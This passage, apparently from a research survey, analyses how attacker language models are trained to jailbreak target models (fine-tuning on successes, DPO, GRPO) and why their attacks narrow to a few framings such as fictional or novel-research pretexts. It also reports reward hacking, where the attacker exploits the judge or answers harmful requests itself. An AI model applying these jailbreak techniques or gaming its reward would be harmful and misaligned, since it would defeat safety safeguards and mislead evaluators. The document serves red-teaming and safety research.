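Several of the theory's assumptions fail for attackers, so narrowing can be slower or faster than predicted. The proofs assume that the model can represent any distribution and fits it exactly. A short fine-tuning run moves the attacker only part of the way, so real narrowing may be slower than the table suggests. Training on one strategy may also make a related new one more likely, which the formula rules out. Finite batches, however, reduce variety. Ferbach and colleagues cite studies by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues that found severe degradation, known as model collapse, when models trained only on their own output. The loops in those studies did not favor any kind of output. An attacker's loop favors successful prompts,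 so it can lose variety through both selection and finite batches.

The theory also assumes that the reward never changes. If a patch makes D stop working, D's share falls and the other families recover, provided they haven't disappeared. The prediction of collapse is therefore strongest for a target that doesn't change.

Finally, r stands for whatever the judge rewards, which may not be real failure. In the earlier case, the judge wrongly counts a quarter of A's failed attacks as successes. After five rounds, A would then make up 28 percent of the attacks instead of 1 percent, and the measured ASR would be 50 percent when the true ASR was 45 percent. More than a quarter of the attacker's attempts would go to its weakest family, although the attacks would look more varied.

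### Writing new attacks from old ones

In MART, Ge and colleagues train the attacker to turn one working attack into another. The attacker and target both start from a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. Before the first round, they train the attacker on about 1,700 hand-written attack prompts, in pairs that share a category of harm and a style of attack. In each later round, the attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones, and a safety reward model picks out the new successes.

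This set-up would narrow the attacks even if the attacker's weights never changed. If each new prompt stays in its parent's family, a family's share of the successes is proportional to its share of the parents times its success rate. Those successes become the next parents, so families with above-average success rates gain share each round. Training the weights adds to this narrowing. A category or style with no surviving parent has no obvious way to return, because the attacker has been trained to stay within the category and style it is given.

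Ge and colleagues ran four rounds and retrained the target each time. The attacker's prompts drew unsafe answers 30, 32, 20 and 10 percent of the time in successive rounds. On a held-out set of hand-written attack prompts, the target's rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.4 to 4.8 percent, as judged by the reward model that had also selected the training data. Human annotators found a smaller drop, from 17.2 to 8.0 percent. An attacker that only received example prompts, without weight updates, drew the fewest unsafe answers of the methods they compared, so training the attacker did help.

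Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because the attacker succeeded only 10 percent of the time, which produced too few examples for another round. They suggest that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, such as human red-teaming. Annotators still found unsafe answers to 8 percent of the hand-written prompts. But the results don't show whether the attacker succeeded less often because the target became safer or because the attacks covered a narrower range. The only comment on diversity is that giving the attacker three example prompts instead of one made its output less varied, and no figure is reported.

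### Searching when successes are rare

Fine-tuning on successes can't begin until the attacker has some successful prompts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, found that a standard pretrained model produced almost none against well-protected targets. Their attacker, ADV-LLM, writes a suffix, which is text added to the end of a harmful request. They start the suffix with a hand-written opening for each target, and the attacker extends it one token at a time. At each step, a search keeps the versions that make the target most likely to start its answer by agreeing. A suffix counts as a success if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

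Sun and colleagues fine-tune the attacker at the end of each of the five rounds, using the successes from all rounds so far. They also lower the sampling temperature over the rounds, from 3.0 to about 1.0. A high temperature flattens the next-token probabilities, so the attacker explores more in the early rounds and concentrates on what worked in the later ones.

Against Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, the trained attacker's first attempt avoided a refusal on 88 percent of the 520 requests used in training. GPT-4, used as a stricter judge, rated 69 percent as real successes. The gap gives a rough idea of how many useless suffixes may have passed the phrase-list check and entered the training data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. On 100 requests from another list, the first attempt worked only 24 percent of the time by the stricter measure, but at least one of 50 attempts worked on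 98 percent of the requests.

That last figure is weak evidence of coverage. Every training example begins with the hand-written opening, so thousands of different suffixes could belong to the same attack family. The comparison with other attackers measures success, transfer to other models, fluency and cost, but not variety.

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, repeat the search throughout training. For each request, the attacker proposes 48 possible next tokens for each of four partial suffixes. The search scores the results by how likely the target is to comply and how natural the text is, and continues with the better ones. The finished suffix goes into a buffer that holds up to 256 examples and prioritizes suffixes that work and score well. The attacker then takes a few small fine-tuning steps on examples from the buffer, and the next search uses the improved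 attacker.

Because the score is graded, the search can find a better suffix for a request even when none has succeeded yet, whereas a pass/fail filter would yield no training example. However, the method needs the target's output probabilities, which a developer has but an outsider with text-only access doesn't.

On held-out requests with ten attempts each, the attacker succeeded 96 percent of the time against Mistral 7B but only 8 percent against Llama 2 7B, both 2023 models. When Paulus and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on suffixes found against Vicuna 13B, an easier target, its success rate on Llama 2 rose to 46 percent. This suggests that its main problem there was a lack of good examples to start from. The judge was again a list of refusal phrases. A stricter judge lowered success rates on two other targets by roughly 10 to 15 points, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

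They also patched two targets with 2,000 of the attacker's prompts each. On the patched Mistral, the success rate of attacks with six attempts fell from 93 to 2 percent. When they resumed training the attacker against the patched targets, the attacker recovered to about a third of its original effectiveness. Testing with only the old attacker would have made the patches look much better than they were.

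### Learning from failures as well

A developer can also use the failed prompts, by pairing each with a better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, uses this loss for a better prompt w and a worse prompt l:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w) / p_old(w)) − log(p(l) / p_old(l))])

p_old is the attacker's distribution before the update, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the update reacts. The loss keeps falling as w gains probability relative to l, however wide the gap becomes. So if one family always wins its comparisons, only the length of training and the learning rate limit how far the attacker moves.

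Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, apply this to attacks that span up to five conversation turns. They create 400 example conversations, in which the attacker writes down its reasoning before each message, and fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on the 100 that are least similar to one another. Of the numbers of examples they tested, 100 gave the best combination of harmfulness and diversity after one round of training. Each of the three rounds then uses 600 goals. The training code resamples the attacks and pairs the version with the highest reward against the one with the lowest. The reward is a classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe plus a diversity score.

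Across six targets, the average ASR rose from 58 percent after the first round to 61 and then 64 percent. Most of the gain came from the weaker models. On Claude 3.5, the gain was 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test requests.

Guo and colleagues measure diversity at each turn of the conversation but don't follow it from round to round. Two of their tables allow a rough comparison. The third-round attacker scores higher than the first-round attacker at every turn, for example 0.66 against 0.56 at the fifth. This is consistent with a diversity reward preventing narrowing, but the evidence is weak. The figures come from separate experiments, one value is 1.29 on a scale that should end near 1, and the score compares attacks on different requests, so some of the variety comes from the requests themselves.

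### Keeping rare families in the training data

The narrowing comes from the mix of prompts in the training set, so the obvious fix is to change the mix. The table shows the effect of four fixes on the example over ten rounds, under the same ideal assumptions as before.

| Training data in each round | A | B | C | D | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest successes only | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 96% | 59% |
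| Successes from all rounds | 8% | 17% | 25% | 50% | 47% |
| 90% newest successes, 10% original prompts | 6% | 6% | 9% | 79% | 54% |
| 50% newest successes, 50% original prompts | 27% | 25% | 22% | 26% | 37% |
| Same number of successes from each family | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 38% |

Pooling the successes of all rounds, as Sun and colleagues do, slows the narrowing because the early, more varied batches stay in the data, though D still dominates eventually. If the developer patches the target between rounds, the pool also accumulates prompts that no longer work, so the developer has to retest them. AdvPrompter's buffer also keeps old examples, but it prioritizes the strongest ones, which works against variety.

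Adding prompts from the original attacker seems to offer the best trade-off in this example. If these prompts make up a tenth of the training data, no family can fall below a tenth of its starting share in an attacker that fits the data, whatever the judge selects. Here, this lowers ASR by 5 points after ten rounds. Ge and colleagues instead add ordinary instructions so that the attacker can still hold a conversation, but this doesn't protect rare attacks.

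The image experiments partly support this repair. When Ferbach and colleagues used two-thirds real images and one-third selected ones, the ten classes stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose. Their mathematical guarantee of staying close to the original holds only if the selected share is below 1/K, where K is the number of images users choose from, so the limit is a quarter for four images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tests a harder case, in which an adversary manipulates the selection. Real images pulled the output back towards the original distribution, but a limited number of them didn't undo the manipulation. By analogy, a few original prompts may keep rare families from disappearing, but they may not correct a judge that consistently rates the wrong ones higher.

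A cap on the number of examples per family works even when one family dominates the successes, but the developer has to recognise the families. Groups based on sentence embeddings may reflect topics rather than strategies, so a cap could preserve every topic and still lose strategies. Removing near-duplicates doesn't replace the cap, because a family with a thousand distinct paraphrases keeps all thousand. Capping the number of examples per request also helps, because otherwise most of the successes come from requests where the attacker already succeeds easily.

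These repairs can only preserve families that the attacker already writes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks can't go beyond what the hand-made templates behind their initial data cover. People also supply the starting strategies for the other systems, through Ge and colleagues' seed prompts and the openings that Sun and colleagues wrote for each target.

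## Reinforcement learning with success as the only reward

Fine-tuning on successes discards every failed attack and makes no distinction between a mildly harmful answer and a disastrous one. Reinforcement learning can use both kinds of information. The developer gives each attack a reward and trains the attacker to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the judge only passes or fails each answer, the average reward is the ASR. If the judge gives a score, the attacker also earns something for a near miss.

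### From REINFORCE to GRPO

Nobody can calculate the average reward over all possible prompts, so the training code estimates from samples how to change the weights. In REINFORCE, the attacker writes an attack x, the judge scores the target's answer, and the code changes the weights in proportion to

(reward − baseline) × gradient of log p(x)

The gradient is the direction of change that raises the attack's probability fastest. The baseline is an estimate of the usual reward, such as the average of recent rewards. Training makes an attack more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

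Hong and colleagues train their attackers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adds a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished attack. Its predictions serve as a baseline for each token. PPO also takes several training steps on the same batch. To keep this stable, it stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved past a set limit, often 20 percent, in the favoured direction. This limits the size of each update but doesn't change the objective.

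Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The attacker writes several attacks for the same goal, and the code compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage then replaces "reward − baseline". This suits red-teaming because some goals are much harder than others. With a single baseline for all goals, a mediocre attack on an easy goal would look better than a clever attack on a hard one.

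Suppose four attacks on one goal score 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the judge counts an attack as a success only if it scores at least 0.5. Fine-tuning on successes would discard all four, so the attacker would learn nothing from them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.2, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.12, which gives advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The attacker therefore becomes more likely to produce the first attack and less likely to produce the last two, although all four failed.

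Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. If the scores were 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last attack would get an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single success alongside three complete failures. If the judge's scores vary at random by a few hundredths, training would then reinforce attacks that scored higher by chance.

### Where the objective leads

All three methods climb towards the same optimum. The derivation is the one used earlier for repeated fine-tuning, with the reward in place of the logarithm of the success rate and β in place of 1/k. If p is the probability of an attack under the current attacker, p₀ its probability under the reference model and r its average reward, the objective equals

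−β × average of log(p / (p₀ × e^(r/β)))

Apart from a constant, this is again a negative multiple of a KL divergence, so the best possible attacker is

p ∝ p₀ × e^(r/β)

The table applies this to the four-family example, with the success rate as the reward. The calculations are this report's own.

| Penalty weight β | A | B | C | D | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 31% |
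| 0.5 | 31% | 28% | 23% | 17% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 18% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 96% | 59% |

Weakening the penalty makes the attacker more effective but also more repetitive. No setting makes it both effective and varied, because the attacker in this example can only reach a high ASR by writing mostly D. Hong and colleagues found the same trade-off in real attackers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the argument general. Dividing the optimum for one output x by the optimum for another output y gives

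p(x) / p(y) = p₀(x) / p₀(y) × e^((r(x) − r(y)) / β)

So the ratio between two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common value, an output whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes about 10^43 times as likely as another that started out equally likely. At Tava's weight of 0.005, the formula would make D about 10^17 times as common as C. Real attackers don't get that far, because training stops after a few dozen or a few hundred updates. The formula describes the end point that training moves toward, so stopping early keeps some of the variety.

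If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential term is 1 and they keep their original ratio, whatever the penalty weight. A rare attack that works as well as a common one therefore remains proportionally rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by rewarding a small language model equally for answering "1" or "2". With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model had preferred from the start. But some runs settled on 2, which the formula can't explain. Chance during training must have decided those runs, much as a small batch can eliminate an attack family.

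Two papers describe the role of the KL penalty differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the average-reward objective itself and treats the penalty as only opposing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does. Both are right about the formula, but the guarantee is of little use to a red-teamer. At β = 0.05, family A still has a positive share, but the attacker would need nearly 4,000 attempts on average to produce one successful example of it.

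How far the optimum narrows also depends on how successes are spread across the prompts in a family. The table assumes that each D prompt works 60 percent of the time. If instead 60 percent of D prompts always worked and the rest never did, and the other families split the same way, an attacker with a very weak penalty would keep all the working prompts in their original proportions. The families would have shares of 26, 29, 26 and 19 percent, as after one ideal round of fine-tuning on successes, and the ASR would approach 100 percent. But an attacker can't learn about each prompt separately, because it generalises across prompts that share a framing, so it will probably end up closer to the table.

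GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method, MARA, that changes the reward. It gives improbable outputs above a quality threshold a bonus just large enough to make all outputs above the threshold equally likely at the optimum. With MARA, the model kept producing both answers in the number task and found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules in a drug-design task. If an attacker were trained this way, nothing would discourage unnatural text that the judge wrongly counts as a success, because the bonus exactly cancels the reference model's influence on successful outputs.

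### The 2022 experiments

Perez, Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), the paper that began the field. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was also Gopher. The attacker wrote opening questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The researchers compared four ways of generating the questions.

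The zero-shot attacker continued a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million such questions drew 18,444 offensive replies. The few-shot attacker's prompt included five of these questions as examples, and more successful questions were more likely to be chosen. The supervised attacker was fine-tuned on the successful zero-shot questions, for a single pass to limit the loss of variety. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised attacker and used advantage actor-critic, an older method that has a critic but lacks PPO's limit on each update.

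The training loss weighted the KL penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, and Perez and colleagues tried three values of α. The table also includes questions that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier data set.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher = more alike) | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
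| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, 78 percent of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot gave unpleasant answers when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so training reinforced that kind of question.

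Lowering α from 0.40 to 0.30 looks like a small change for such an effect. The effect is large partly because the reward, −log(1 − q), has no upper limit as q approaches 1, where q is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. Dividing α by 1 − α gives β values of about 0.67 and 0.43. Taken at face value, the formula for the optimum then makes a question with q = 0.99 about 350 times as likely as an equally natural one with q = 0.5 when α is 0.40, and about 9,000 times as likely when α is 0.30.

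Another test in the same paper makes reinforcement learning look less necessary. A much smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters and without further training, drew offensive replies 13.4 percent of the time when the examples it was given were almost always the most successful questions. That nearly matches the large attacker with the strongest penalty, and its self-BLEU was only 33.7. But 36 percent of its questions were themselves offensive, against 13.5 percent for the trained attacker, so part of its success came from asking offensive questions. No choice of examples brought the rate of offensive replies close to 42 percent.

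These results come from a 2022 chatbot that accepted many bad premises. Against a target that refuses most requests, an untrained attacker would produce far fewer successful examples for the developer to choose from.

### AdvGRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, applies GRPO to current attackers and calls the method AdvGRPO. The attackers are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 is both the target and the judge during training. For each goal, the attacker writes eight single-message attacks or holds four conversations, in which it can adapt to the target's replies.

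The reward has two or three channels. The main one scores the target's answer, with each part rated from 0 to 10:

attack reward = relevance × (harm + detail) / 200

Multiplying by relevance gives an off-topic answer a score of zero. A second channel scores the attack itself for keeping to the goal, following the strategy in the attacker's instructions and reading fluently. For models that reason before they write, a third channel rewards short reasoning that stays committed to the task. The code normalises each channel within its group before adding them, so that a channel with little variation still affects the total. The reward covers more than success, but no part of it rewards variety.

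The training works very well by the usual measure, ASR. On held-out requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's ASR against GPT-4.1 rose from 23 to 79 percent with single messages and from 59 to 90 percent in conversations. A separate classifier judged these tests. A reasoning model rose from zero to 79 percent; it had started at zero largely because it recognised the task and refused. Removing a model's refusals did not substitute for the training, since a version of the same 14-billion-parameter base with its refusals removed scored 53 percent in conversations, slightly less than the original.

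The attacks also worked on models that weren't used in training. The conversational attacker broke three smaller open models on 82 to 93 percent of requests. High transfer doesn't imply broad coverage, because a single framing that works on many models would produce the same numbers.

SEMA, an earlier GRPO attacker, writes all its messages for a conversation in advance, without seeing any replies. Against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench, SEMA scored 92.5 percent and AdvGRPO, built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, scored 90.0. On HarmBench, another public list, AdvGRPO led by 91.0 to 84.5. Both attackers trained on AdvBench goals, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that SEMA may have overfitted to them, while an attacker that reacts to replies generalises better. The pattern roughly repeats on all three unseen targets, but the two systems differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the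 effect of reacting to replies by itself.

The AdvGRPO attacker settled on a few similar framings. In the printed samples, it almost always presents the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Some of this narrowness may come from the second reward channel, which gives the attacker credit for following the strategy in its instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they didn't try training with several different instructions.

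### Why more random tokens didn't bring new strategies

A common way to make a model less repetitive is to raise its entropy, which measures how uncertain its next token is. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and high when many are equally likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that act on entropy.

The first adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. The bonus applies only to the first five tokens of each attack, where they expected the attacker to choose its strategy, and only when average entropy falls below a set level. It grows when the attacker is doing badly, to encourage exploration. Entropy stayed moderate when the bonus's maximum weight was 0.1, but at 0.15 entropy grew out of control and the attacks became incoherent.

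The other method, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), has no bonus. It estimates whether each token will raise or lower entropy in the next update, then gives one group more weight and the other less until their effects cancel out. Here the two effects were already close to balance, so OPEFO changed the token weights by no more than about 12 percent.

They trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks per goal from each.

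| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (higher = more alike) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus lowered ASR by ten points and made the wording somewhat more varied. The attacker sometimes replaced the novel with a documentary, a screenplay or a training course, but the attack was still a harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. With OPEFO, the attacker kept writing about novels.

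A calculation for this report suggests why. Entropy in this table is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. An attacker that chooses evenly among four families has only log 4, or about 1.4 nats, more entropy than one that always uses the same family. In a 100-token prompt, that is 0.014 nats per token, while the entropy bonus raised the average by 0.58. Nearly all the entropy in a prompt comes from choices of wording, so an attacker can far exceed an entropy target without changing its strategy. Counting only the first five tokens makes the choice of family a larger share of the entropy, but the attacker can still vary its opening words and continue with the same plan.

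The reward gives the attacker no reason to do anything else. If the novel framing works on a goal, a different framing gains probability only if it works better. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the training signal needs to measure strategies or meaning, for example through a bonus for novelty.

Their comparison leaves out the untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety the training removed. They also judged strategies by reading samples rather than counting labels. Tava's later experiments track the loss of variety from the start of training to find the step that causes it.

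### Exploiting the judge

Developers call it reward hacking when an attacker learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In AdvGRPO's conversations, the attacker often began answering the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to do it. The training code now sets the second channel's reward to zero when it detects signs of this, such as numbered lists and blocks of code. Scoring faithfulness to the goal guards against another shortcut, where the attacker drifts to an easier request that the target will answer.

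The main reward still gives a completely harmless answer half the maximum score if it is fully relevant and detailed (10 × (0 + 10) / 200 = 0.5). An attacker could therefore earn steady rewards by making requests sound so innocent that the target gives a long, safe answer. The separate classifier used for the final tests reduces the risk that such answers inflate the reported ASR, but it doesn't stop the attacker from learning to elicit them.

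A KL penalty protects against only some of this. It discourages gibberish, but it barely penalizes a fluent question that happens to confuse the judge.

### Rare successes and warm starts

With a pass/fail judge, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails. If 1 percent of attacks succeed, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no success. A graded reward helps, as in the earlier group of four, if the scores of failed attacks reflect how close they came to succeeding.

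*Learning to Attack and Defend* describes RL-Hammer, a GRPO attacker for prompt injection, as getting a graded signal from several targets. An attack that breaks a weak target can then earn part of the reward before any attack works on a strong one. The benefit depends on the targets sharing weaknesses. Otherwise, the attacker becomes very good at attacking the weak target.

Another solution is a warm start, which means training the attacker on an easier task first. Perez and colleagues started reinforcement learning from their supervised attacker, and AdvGRPO starts its conversational attackers from its single-message attackers.

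A warm start can reduce variety if the fine-tuned model also becomes the reference for the KL penalty, as it did for Perez and colleagues, because the penalty then keeps the attacker close to a model whose attacks are already less varied. In the four-family example, reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 after one ideal round of fine-tuning on successes ends with D at 78 percent instead of 67, and A at 2 percent instead of 5.

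A developer can avoid this by starting from the fine-tuned model but keeping the original as the reference, which makes the optimum the same as without the warm start. AdvGRPO's code makes this easy because it trains only a small set of added weights, so switching them off gives back the original model. However, the attacker still starts out producing fewer examples of the rare families and may stop producing them before the penalty can bring them back.

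## Where the narrowing of attacks begins in the training loop

The attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* ended up with a few similar framings, but comparing finished attackers can't show when the variety disappeared or which step of the loop removed it. Tava followed three attackers update by update to check whether the same loss of variety occurs with other models and a simpler reward. In a later experiment, Tava looked for the cause.

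### Three runs with the same outcome

The attacker in the earlier study was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The only reward was the judge's verdict. The attacker's instructions contained the request but suggested no strategies, which removes one possible explanation for the narrow framings in *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

GRPO has known faults that could narrow an attacker by accident, so Tava added safeguards. The code divides every attack's loss by the same constant, because dividing by each attack's own length gives the tokens of long attacks less weight. It skips an update if fewer than 64 attacks carry a training signal, and it raises the learning rate gradually at the start of each update. Three runs with different random seeds each completed 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates. The table gives the fraction of its original spread that the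 attacker has kept (ADR) and how often its first attempt worked against the unpatched target.

| Attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ADR 1.08, success 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| 16 | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| 24 | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

In two runs diversity rose before it fell. ADR reached 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and 1.66 after the second in run 2, while run 3 started at 1.01 and declined. All three runs first dropped below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates, with some reversals later. Requests for the content in another format, such as a summary or a list, fell from 53 percent of successful attacks over the first three updates to 16 percent over the last three. Requests presented as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14 to 63 percent over the same periods.

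Tava ended the runs partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that all three were clearly below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping in response to those results makes the final figures look more certain than they are. The last check used new samples, but they came from the same attackers and the same 26 requests, and 47 to 74 percent of the texts had also appeared in the previous set. Still, a fourth run with these settings, in the later study, fell to 0.55, so the loss seems real.

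### Six possible causes

The later study names six places where the narrowing could begin. Each leads to a different expectation.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| The target adapts, so fewer attacks still work | Little or no narrowing against a frozen target |
| Some attacks have an edge from the start | Attacks like earlier successes work more often, even against a frozen target |
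| The reward reinforces success | Successes are more alike than the whole batch, and their families grow in the next one |
| The cap of 512 training examples distorts the sample | The chosen examples are less varied than all the eligible ones |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region | Halving the learning rate prevents narrowing |
| The measure misleads | ADR falls only because attacks get longer, and other measures stay level |

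Tava trained three attackers from the same starting weights with the same seed. The first trained against a target that the code patched as in the earlier study (co-training), the second against a frozen target, and the third against a patched target but with half the learning rate. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of all 208 test attacks that worked against the unpatched target.

| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
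|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| ASR after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| ASR after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava had planned only the first 12 updates and added the rest after seeing the results. After those 12 updates, the attacks in the frozen arm had clearly narrowed, but the co-trained arm's loss of 0.109 was still within the margin of error.

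### Patching the target may delay the loss

An attacker can lose its variety even when the target is never patched. The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen target than against the co-trained one, the opposite of what target adaptation predicts. By update 24 the two attackers were about equal, and their order reversed when Tava drew new attacks from them (0.562 for the frozen arm and 0.516 for the co-trained one).

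Tava also concludes that patching delayed the loss by about six updates, but this is less certain. The two arms had identical settings until the first patch, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at that point. The co-trained run was also unusually varied at update 12. The three earlier runs, which also patched the target, were at 0.70 to 0.76, so the typical gap to the frozen arm is closer to 0.27 than 0.40. The frozen run is three standard deviations below the average of the four patched runs, but four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If runs are normally distributed, a fifth patched run would fall at least that far from the average by chance about 8 percent of the time, by this report's calculation.

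The patches were also small, with at most 96 training pairs and about 12 optimiser steps each. From the eighth patch on, the target had shifted towards the preferred answer on every training pair that Tava checked. But in the last four updates, the co-trained attacker's new attacks still worked 57 to 65 percent of the time, so the target had learned to resist little beyond its training examples. A more thorough patch might affect the attacker differently.

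### The training sample and the size of the updates

In each batch, about 1,170 to 1,490 attacks carried a training signal, and the code drew 512 of them. These 512 had 98 to 101 percent of the diversity of the full batch. In the three earlier runs, the attack families' shares of the 512 differed from their shares of all eligible attacks by 1.6 percentage points on average. Tava rules out the cap of 512 as the source of the narrowing, and a random draw of this size is unlikely to favour one kind of attack.

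Most updates left the attacker at an average KL divergence below 3 from the original model, but the frozen arm's second update raised it to 2,562. The arm with the largest jumps in divergence was also the first to narrow, so the jumps may have made it narrow sooner. They can't be the main cause of the narrowing, because the half-rate attacker had no such jumps and still lost 30 percent of its spread.

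Halving the learning rate seems to have mostly slowed everything down, so the half-rate attacker's higher final ADR doesn't mean that slow training preserves variety. After 12 updates, this attacker had lost almost no variety, but few of its attacks worked. When Tava compared the arms at an ASR between 40 and 50 percent, average ADR was 0.93 for the co-trained attacker, 0.75 for the half-rate one and 0.68 for the one with the frozen target. Each average comes from only one to four checkpoints.

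### Whether the attacks really became more alike

Length is again a confounder, because the average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. Comparing only pairs of similar length raises the final ADR from 0.55 to 0.68 in the co-trained arm, from 0.52 to 0.57 in the frozen arm and from 0.71 to 0.84 in the half-rate arm. Length may therefore account for about half of the drop in ADR in the half-rate arm, but much less of the drop in the frozen arm.

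A measure of the distance between attacks, based on shared three-word sequences, barely changed in any arm. Tava explains that it was close to its maximum from the start, because two attacks on the same request share few such sequences. It would also miss the most visible change, which is that by the end at least 80 percent of training attacks in the co-trained and frozen arms began with the same four words. In a pair of 50-word attacks, a shared four-word opening lowers the distance by only about 0.02 (two shared sequences out of 94).

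The attacker was using much the same pattern for every request, rather than a different best strategy for each. The average distance between attacks on different requests fell (for example, from 0.232 to 0.136 in the co-trained arm) almost as steeply as the distance between attacks on the same request.

Counting families would have missed some of this narrowing. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of families became more even, while the average distance between attacks from the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. All these distances come from one embedding model, so the shared openings are useful evidence because they don't depend on it.

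### Attacks near earlier successes work more often

For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request in the previous batch. If that neighbour had succeeded, the new attack succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often between updates 2 and 12, and 10 to 14 points more often after that. Some requests are easier to attack than others, but this can't explain the difference because Tava compared attacks on the same request. The advantage was about the same in all three arms and didn't shrink noticeably after a patch.

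Shared openings show the same pattern. Attacks with the batch's most common four-word opening had a success rate 5 to 16 percentage points higher than the others. In the co-trained arm, the share of attacks with the most common opening rose from between 7 and 16 percent around updates 7 to 11 to more than 80 percent at the end. The attacker mostly stopped using other openings, even though they still worked 52 percent of the time over the last six updates, compared with 62 percent for the most common one.

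It isn't clear where this edge comes from. The judge may be more likely to count some kinds of answer as failures, or the target may have a weak spot. The attacker may also be better at familiar patterns, in which case training produced part of the edge. But some of it was there early. Over the first three updates of the three earlier runs, hypothetical framing made up 7 to 8 percent of attacks and 10 to 18 percent of successes, so it worked 1.3 to 2.7 times as often as the average attack.

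### From the verdict to the next batch

Tava concludes that the narrowing probably begins between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next batch. Some kinds of attack succeed more often than others, and the group-relative advantage makes those kinds more probable, so the next batch contains more of them.

A calculation for this report shows how this would work in the co-trained arm. Around updates 7 to 12, the most common opening worked 35 percent of the time and the others 21 percent. If that opening has a 12 percent share and all groups are alike, its average advantage is +0.29 and that of the others is −0.04. Later, with success rates of 62 and 52 percent and a share of 85 percent, the advantages are +0.03 and −0.17. Tava's measurements are close to these, at +0.07 to +0.28 for the common opening and −0.01 to −0.07 for the others over updates 9 to 14, then about zero and −0.12 to −0.18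 over updates 17 to 21. So training first promotes the common opening and later suppresses the rest. Once one pattern dominates a group, a slightly less reliable pattern falls below the group's average even if it often works.

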